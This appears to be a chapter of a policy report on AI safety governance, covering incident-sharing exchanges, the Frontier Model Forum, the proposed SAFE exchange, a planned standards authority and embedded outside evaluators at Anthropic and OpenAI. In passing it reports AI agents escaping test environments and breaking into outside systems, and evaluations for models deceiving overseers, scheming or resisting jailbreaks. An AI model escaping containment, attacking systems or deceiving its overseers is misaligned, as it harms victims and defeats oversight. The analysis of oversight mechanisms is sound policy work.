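Free exchanges also have problems. In 2020 security professionals formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to block criminals exploiting the pandemic, for instance with websites that imitated health authorities. It attracted more than 4,000 members. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tracked what the coalition added to the information defenders already had.

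The coalition mostly collected data from existing industry sources. Members could also submit suspicious website names, but the coalition first checked these against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security products, so many never reached its list. This check kept innocent websites off the list, but it also made it hard for volunteers to add websites that commercial products had not yet flagged. Only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of the names on the list were related to COVID-19.

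The volunteers added most in that small part of the list. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4 per cent of all the names when the coalition added them, but only 25.1 per cent of the COVID-related ones, so about three-quarters of the warnings on the coalition's chosen subject were new.

A member exchange might do best to concentrate on problems that commercial providers don't yet cover and have its own experts check new reports. If an AI exchange accepted warnings only after a commercial auditor had reproduced them, it would have fewer false alarms, but it would repeat the coalition's mistake with the newest dangers.

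### One payer for a common catalogue

MITRE also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that companies can be sure they are discussing the same one. Nearly every security product depends on the catalogue, but the US government paid for it through a single contract.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended it at the last moment by 11 months, to March 2026, without adding a second funder. Some board members announced a non-profit foundation that would seek other funding, and in May the European Union opened its own vulnerability database.

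A rival catalogue protects users if the original closes, but the two can give the same flaw different numbers, leaving defenders unsure whether they have fixed one problem or two. A second threat feed doesn't create this confusion, and it can identify attackers that the first misses. AI developers may therefore want several teams to search for failures but a single system for naming them.

Shared services can also lapse with much less public notice. In 2021, the FAA stopped adding to its public database of near mid-air collisions because of a software change. It still kept the records, but researchers and helicopter operators could no longer look them up there. NASA's better-known reporting system also has a single funder, the FAA, so its independence from the regulator doesn't extend to its budget.

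### Adapting these designs to a few AI developers

Anonymity works better in aviation than it could among the leading AI developers. One airline among 46 is hard to identify from a report about a confusing instruction. With only five or six developers, a description of the model or its test environment would often reveal the company. An AI exchange would have to rely more on colour labels and legal protection to limit what recipients can do with a report, and on protecting employees from retaliation by their managers.

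An AI incident exchange would also need to stay separate from enforcement without letting companies use it to hide serious incidents. Aviation does this by running voluntary and compulsory reporting side by side. An air traffic controller can report a mistake confidentially but must still report certain losses of separation between aircraft, and the immunity for voluntary reports does not cover accidents. AI developers could similarly share near misses in confidence while reporting actual breaches to a government.

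Routine data could make the contribution rule fairer. Each developer might send the exchange its results from the same monthly containment tests and a count of the agent actions its monitors blocked. A developer with no incidents would still have something to contribute, and the operator would notice if the data stopped arriving. Developers would probably resist, because the data could reveal how heavily they use their agents and how well their safeguards work. A non-profit operator would address part of that concern by never showing one company's data to another, as MITRE does for the airlines.

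If developers paid dues, the exchange would not depend on one government contract, but it could come to depend on its largest member. If that member paid 40 per cent of the budget, it could threaten to leave whenever the exchange asked for an embarrassing report. Public money or contributions from insurers would weaken that threat, and a year's budget in reserve would give users more than a day's warning if a funder withdrew.

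## Observation of AI: bodies run by the developers

The largest AI developers exchange warnings through their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. In the second half of 2026, more than 120 technology companies proposed an exchange for incidents involving AI agents, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards authority. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models directly, without a shared body.

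### Six members and a small fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its executive director described it to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). US tax law puts it in the same category as trade associations and chambers of commerce, which exist to serve their members. It has a policy against lobbying, which partly meets the National Commission's objection to letting an industry's lobbying group run that industry's safety body. The founders planned an executive board to lead the Forum and an advisory board of people with more varied backgrounds to suggest priorities.

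The Forum allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in almost three years, according to Meserole. Much of this probably came through its AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with money from the four founders, foundations and private donors. Even if the six members had paid all of it in equal shares, each would have contributed only about $560,000 a year. The total is about a tenth of the 2010 budget of INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. However, INPO inspects reactors, while the Forum mostly writes guidance, funds research and passes on information.

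### What members may tell one another

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include poisoned training data and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.
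- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A member might tell the others who seems to be attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and at first only member firms could receive the information. The Forum had already practised on less sensitive material, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats. The two companies gave up little by this, because they were publishing the material anyway. The agreement adds to this only if members also share information they would rather keep private.

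The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on *dual-use* prompts, which are requests that could come from a scientist or someone planning an attack. It plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

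But the update gives no numbers. Outsiders can't learn how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or whether anyone fixed a weakness as a result. NASA, by contrast, publishes monthly counts of the aviation reports it receives and the alerts it issues.

The Forum also does not mention any minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's. The public would not notice if one member sent nothing, though the other five might.

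Meserole told Congress that exchanges should focus on the usefulness of warnings rather than their number. That is fair, but the Forum could still publish something more informative than a count without revealing secrets. For example, it might report that members sent 40 warnings in a year and that 25 of them led another member to change a safeguard within a month.

### The Forum and the incidents of summer 2026

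The June break-in at an Australian government health site and the July breach of Hugging Face, both involving OpenAI's agents, were obvious occasions for using the channel. Anthropic's models had also attacked real targets during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. If one company had told the other how its agents got out, the other could have checked its own test environments.

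No public information shows whether this happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three documents on the subject, the latest from 12 May 2026, before either of OpenAI's incidents. Members may have learned about one another's accidents that summer through the Forum or only from the news.

The agreement would have been of limited use in any case. Hugging Face and the Australian government are not members, so neither was entitled to a warning under the 2025 terms. The categories were also written mainly for attacks *on* models. An agent that attacks somebody else might count as a weakness in a model or as a sign of dangerous autonomy, but there is no category for incidents in general. Sharing is voluntary, and a company reluctant to report an embarrassing accident could also reasonably argue that the agreement didn't cover it.

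### An exchange for everyone else

Hugging Face then helped Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat draft a different exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia and others founded on 27 July 2026. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, invited comments on the draft in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (The Linux Foundation, 2026).

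SAFE is only partly a developer consortium. Many of the companies behind it use AI agents or sell security products, so it looks more like the banks' exchange, FS-ISAC, than like the Forum. Its users have a stronger interest in hearing about dangerous agents than in protecting the reputation of their developers.

The draft sets deadlines, which the Forum's published terms do not. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a member would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. A member that discovered such an exposure on a Friday morning would have to tell its customers by Monday morning and the exchange by Thursday. Four business days is quick for a legal department, but it is slow if other companies' agents can exploit the same weakness within hours.

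Much would depend on when the deadline starts to run. If it runs from when the company discovers the incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets extra time, and no deadline helps if nobody is monitoring for incidents. The draft also calls for prompt notice to any affected organisation, which matters because the victim of an escaped agent may have no business relationship with the company that built it.

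SAFE would collect reports of near misses as well as actual breaches. Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also pointed out that the usual systems for reporting software flaws suit agents badly, because when an agent misuses access it should never have had, there may be no software flaw to catalogue or patch.

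Near misses are also the easiest events to hide. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report them, but a duty to publish an account within 30 days would make them less willing. If the duty covers only actual incidents, companies will be tempted to classify borderline cases as near misses, so someone other than the reporting company would have to classify them.

The draft offers no legal immunity like that the FAA gives pilots, and a private exchange couldn't grant any. It calls for members to focus on learning rather than blame, while respecting their existing legal and contractual duties. SAFE can promise to keep a report confidential, but that promise would not bind a regulator or court seeking it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed three months after the draft appeared, gives companies' lawyers a new reason to be cautious.

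The draft also says that no single vendor should control the findings. This would have been hard to believe while Nvidia led the alliance, since it sells chips to many of the companies that might have to report. In September Nvidia handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, which presents itself as a neutral home, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. Bank of America eventually did the same with Visa, but Nvidia did it in just over a month. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists SAFE among the alliance's active projects. But at about the same time, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* was still asking for comments on the draft, so companies were not yet exchanging reports under final rules.

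### Would two exchanges split the reports?

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance. InfoCom's list of ten prominent alliance members doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, but the alliance has more than 100 members in total.

The two exchanges would collect partly different information. The Forum covers biological and chemical dangers, which matter less to a company that uses AI agents to process payments. SAFE covers the model and also the software, monitoring tools and human operators around it. If most reports would go to only one of the two exchanges, little is lost by running both.

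The Forum and SAFE exchanges overlap on agent incidents, and each could receive only part of the information about one. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a bank. The developer knows what instructions the agent had and which safeguard failed, while the bank knows what the agent did on its network. If the developer reports only to the Forum and the bank only to SAFE, neither exchange can explain the whole attack.

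Splitting similar reports between exchanges can also hide a pattern. Suppose four companies have the same kind of failure, and an analyst needs three similar reports to recognise it. A single exchange would receive all four. If each company chose between two exchanges by tossing a coin, there would be a 37.5 per cent chance that each exchange received only two reports, too few to recognise the pattern. This would not happen if companies reported to both exchanges, or if the exchanges shared anonymised reports.

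AI reporting channels rarely work together. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* finds that the channels collect different information, classify harms in incompatible ways and have different rules on what they can share. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers' models has to report it to each developer separately. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had recommended a central organisation to sort and coordinate such reports.

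In testimony two months before the SAFE draft appeared, Meserole argued against creating entirely new channels. He thinks building on channels whose members already trust one another would be faster. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but trust does take time to build. His argument is weaker for companies that the existing channel excludes. The Forum said in February that it wants its practices to work with other reporting systems as they emerge, and a shared report format would be an easy first step.

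### A standards authority that lost its supervisor

The planned standards authority began as a proposal for a government-backed body. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, made the proposal in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The leading developers would fund the body, which would test their most advanced models before release for deceptive behaviour and for dangerous skills in biology and cyberattacks. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

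李 reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly with industry, but that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing in September.

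By late September they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a list of possible functions: supporting outside testing before a model's release, setting rules for reporting incidents, certifying auditors and specifying how developers should carry out their existing safety promises.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards authority, as reported in September 2026 | FINRA, the brokers' regulator |
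|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Backing from Washington and seats on the board | No oversight | A federal agency reviews its rules and penalties |
| Who must take part | Nobody at first; later, any developer of an advanced model released in the US | Not settled | Nearly every broker that deals with the public |
| Does it examine members itself? | Yes, by testing models up to 30 days before release | Under dispute | Yes |
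| Main sanction | Eventually, no US release without a pass | Not set out | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

The authority's founders say they are copying FINRA, but FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law. A voluntary body can't impose a penalty worse than leaving. Suppose a failed test would delay a new model by two months and cost its developer $500 million in lost sales, while quitting the authority would cost $200 million in business lost through reduced trust. A developer that cared only about money would quit. The authority could still enforce rules that cost little to follow, such as a standard form for reporting incidents, but it would be weakest when a failed test could delay an important release.

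Large customers or insurers could change this by requiring membership, as the nuclear plants' insurer does with INPO. A government could also change it by accepting the authority's certificates, though developers would then have more to gain from keeping the tests easy.

### Should the authority test models itself?

The working group planning the authority disagrees about this, according to 李. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Some members think CAISI has too few resources for the increasingly complex tests that advanced models need, and want to supplement its tests. The group hasn't settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

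Like INPO, a developer-funded body could probably afford better testers than a government office can, and its owners could give it early access to their models. But those owners would control the body that tested them, which OSHA's independence rule forbids for product laboratories.

Testing would also conflict with the authority's planned job of certifying auditors, because the authority would be deciding which of its competitors could operate. It might refuse to certify an auditor that had criticised one of its owners, or set requirements that only a large firm could afford. This is a reason to leave the tests to others and limit the authority to assigning and paying certified auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment.

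The reported candidates for scientific adviser show how small this field is. One, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which the authority might have to certify. Another, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The list also includes former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as a possible leader. 李 cautions that the planners had not yet approached everyone on it.

### Who would be left out

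Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face evaluation in the first round. The authority would write the criteria for which models are advanced enough to evaluate, and could include these companies later. Being left out would save them the cost of testing. But Hassabis told Axios, according to TechCentral, that he expects developers to see being tested as a mark of prestige. If he is right, a company outside the first round could lose customers to the three founders without having failed any test.

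The founders might also choose a test that suits their own products. For example, they could require every developer to show that it can switch off a dangerous model within an hour. A company that runs its models on its own computers could comply, but one that lets people download them could not, however well it had tested them. Some version of the rule might be justified, because a model that nobody can recall is harder to make safe. An independent board would be better placed to judge this than three companies that compete with open models. Hassabis's original design gave the open-source community a place on the board, but the current plan's membership rules are still undecided.

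### A plan in December 2026

As of December 2026, it is safest to treat the authority as a plan with no published charter. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan noted that The Next Web had not independently verified that report. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed in September only that work on such a body was under way. One aggregator website has described the authority as launched, but it is a weaker source than these.

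Hassabis, one of its founding figures, stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, but he still chairs Google DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The White House accord has moved faster. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories, who include Meta, Nvidia and the authority's three founders, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. Developers will therefore choose auditors before the authority exists to certify any. If the authority later sets a demanding standard, some developers may have to replace auditors they have just hired, so they have a reason to prefer a standard that those auditors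 already meet.

### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results that August.

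Each company reported some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

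Having developers test each other's models costs little because each company has already built the tests, and the testers know the technology as well as anyone. A competitor has no obvious reason to flatter the model it is testing. It might be too harsh, but the other company can be just as harsh in return. That threat could encourage fairness or, if the exchange became routine, an unspoken agreement to be lenient with each other. Favours would be harder to return if five developers were paired at random.

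The 2025 exercise took place after the models were on sale, so it could not have stopped a dangerous release. It also did not cover how either company used its models internally or protected them from theft. Testing before release would require a company to show a competitor its next product. Wider disputes between companies can also affect access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

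By September 2026, rival developers were reportedly negotiating an agreement to test one another's models. Its value will depend mainly on whether it covers unreleased models and whether the company being tested can stop the tester from publishing its results.

### Expertise, self-interest and the missing numbers

Supporters of these bodies tend to stress knowledge and speed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, hoped that Hassabis's design would promote innovation while preventing any single model from causing a disaster. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher at Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that pooling incidents through SAFE would reveal common weaknesses and save companies from repeating one another's work. These arguments are strongest for exchanges, because developers are the main users of the information they share there.

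Critics doubt that developers will act against their own interests. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical, according to Stan. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects instead to White House control, and wants independent bodies to set standards and carry out audits. His argument supports a private authority only if the developers don't run it. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information, as 李 reports it, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

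No published data can show whether membership of any of these bodies raises or lowers a developer's safety investment, because developers don't publish safety budgets on a common basis. Even if they did, researchers could learn little by comparing six members with one non-member, xAI, which TechCentral describes as the only major developer outside the Forum in July 2026.

Even the Forum's $10 million, the closest thing to a figure for extra spending, doesn't show that there was any. If each of six members would have given $1 million to outside researchers anyway, and now gives it through a joint fund, the fund would report $6 million in new grants but total spending would be unchanged.

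Comparing each company before and after it joined would avoid some of these problems. But Amazon and Meta would probably have spent more on safety after they joined in 2024 anyway, because models became far more capable. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members offers a better opportunity. If several companies applied, the Forum could admit them in random order and ask all of them for the same information on safety staff, spending and containment tests from the start. Researchers could then compare the companies that had joined with those still waiting, although with so few companies they could detect only a large difference.

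## Observation of AI: outside evaluators and commercial auditors

Outsiders were testing AI models before the developers had any joint body. OpenAI says it has used outside testers since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, four months before the Frontier Model Forum began. For GPT-5, in 2025, outside teams checked whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. In autumn 2026, some of these teams began moving into the developers' offices.

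### Who the evaluators are and what they live on

METR, the best-known evaluator, is a non-profit that relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is roughly seven times what the Frontier Model Forum allocated to research and evaluations in almost three years, although donors may spread their commitments over a long period.

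According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it uses the access and tokens they provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that withdrew this support would therefore set back METR's other work as well as the evaluation.

The access is probably worth more to METR than the tokens. METR lists 15 reports on named models between March 2023 and September 2026, and it did the work for 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. An evaluator can test those without permission, but it needs permission to study unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

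SecureBio and Transluce are non-profits too. Transluce studies how AI models behave and also makes Docent, a tool for analysing what agents do. Apollo Research is harder to classify. It became known for its research on scheming, but it also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it could one day study a developer that is also its customer.

Goodfire makes software that examines the inner workings of models. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, which seems fair. But if a client might one day buy an evaluator for far more than it would ever pay in fees, the evaluator's investors have a reason to keep that client happy, and rules about fees would not address this incentive. The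 managers of a charity couldn't keep the proceeds of such a sale, which is another argument for Hansmann's non-profits.

Commercial assessors include Accenture's Faculty, the benchmarking company Vals AI, the security tester Irregular and the defence contractor Booz Allen. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, who thinks many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His company sells a competing service, but a buyer who wanted to know whether a model was safe would have the same complaint.

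Charitable status hasn't settled doubts about evaluators' independence. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson pointed out that he did so after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. The field can't avoid such ties altogether, because most people who understand these models well have worked with the people who build them, but it can disclose the ties and impose waiting periods between jobs. OpenAI has included both measures in its protocols for embedded assessors.

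### From approved reports to a desk in the office

Before 2026, outside reviewers mostly saw what the developer chose to share. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers who work this way can miss a problem because they don't know what to ask.

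METR's later reviews also assessed whether Anthropic had supplied enough information to support its claims. METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research and noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR also said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. The public could therefore read METR's view of the argument but could not check much of the evidence for it.

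Several developers took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, who then approved what non-public information METR could include in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for a new model, a schedule that suits risks that arise before release.

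OpenAI kept tighter control over individual evaluations. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the summary of METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Favourable sentences in such a summary are weak evidence, because readers can't tell whether an earlier draft contained less favourable ones.

Outside evaluators also had limited capacity. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face breach. They had two days on site at first, later extended to six, Mother Jones reports, and had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

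Anthropic gave METR much better terms in October. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

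Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share those details when the stakes justify it. The six also work separately from METR's other staff, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

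These terms apply only at the top of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the bottom tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is now in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Waiting is sensible caution with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which decides who moves up.

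Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Even with more staff, METR could only report, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change.

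### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on different terms. Apollo and Transluce have described theirs in the most detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these two agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
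|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Employee-like, with the exceptions above | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected evaluations and transcripts |
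| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff on an approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
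| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo can publish from staff conversations | Transluce controls the text, but can publish results only on released models |

The limit on what Apollo can publish from staff conversations could keep important facts out of its report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo confirms it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't confirm it independently, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn that the monitoring system was off. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, since an engineer can be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' remarks become public.

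Transluce's restriction keeps results on unreleased models out of public view. Outsiders may need those results most, because a model can escape from a test environment long before customers use it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also complain to the committee about problems with access. The committee will therefore receive information that OpenAI's managers haven't filtered, but the public has to trust it to act on that information.

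Transluce will also report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This report may be one of the pilot's most useful products, because other evaluators could use it to judge how developers treat them.

METR will study OpenAI's largest training run to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

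Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to debug training runs and improve alignment. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less than an independent assessment would, even though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says the access it has been given is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She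 values interviews because employees tell assessors what they are missing. Old messages would also be useful, because people wrote them without an assessor in mind.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but the lack of standards can't fully explain why OpenAI limited access, because Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and gave METR much broader access.

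OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. The timing doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the three, and they are not neutral witnesses, having just lost their jobs. Embedded evaluation depends on candid staff, and whatever OpenAI's reason, those who remain may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

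Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they still don't meet Altman's pledge. ITPro disagrees that OpenAI signed freely, and reads the company's own reference to the White House accord as an admission that political pressure forced it to sign. If ITPro is right, the access might shrink again once the pressure eases.

### What evaluators want, and how much an audit can promise

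AI's nearest equivalent to an association of evaluators had published its demands before either company announced terms. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with five conditions:

- Developers do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it and pay it nothing that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
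- Each developer embeds several evaluators with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, their access and their terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions last for a limited time and protect only intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety.
- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
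- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The condition on ownership would exclude a developer consortium from embedded evaluation. The planned standards authority would also fail this condition if it ran its own tests. The ban on other significant business could exclude a large consulting firm that assesses a developer while helping clients adopt that developer's products.

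OpenAI's terms fall short of what the letter asks for on access and, perhaps more seriously, on redaction. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a right to request the removal of "non-public information" could cover most of a report. METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to the letter's requests. METR's donors also give it some of the financial protection that the signatories want and that smaller evaluators lack.

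The letter's signatories cite AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. METR adopted it early for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Standardized disclosure makes weak terms easier to spot but doesn't strengthen them.

Many of the signatories, including the heads of Vals AI and Transluce, work for evaluators and would gain if every developer had to embed several evaluators. The signatories ask for evaluators with deep technical expertise but don't propose who should check that expertise.

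Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The developers' planned authority would do part of the same job by certifying auditors, but the audited companies would control it.

Brundage and colleagues also define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors must have more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting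 point for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

On that scale, METR's work at Anthropic probably approaches level 2. Transluce's pilot is harder to grade because it combines unusual access to models with a narrow question and a host that approves each extra request. None of these arrangements comes near level 4, because an assessor that sees only what its host has agreed to show can't rule out that the host is hiding something elsewhere.

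Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen within days. METR's assessment of one OpenAI training run, for instance, may be of little use in judging the next one. A developer that wanted continuous assurance would need evaluators on site more or less permanently, which would cost much more than a six-week pilot.

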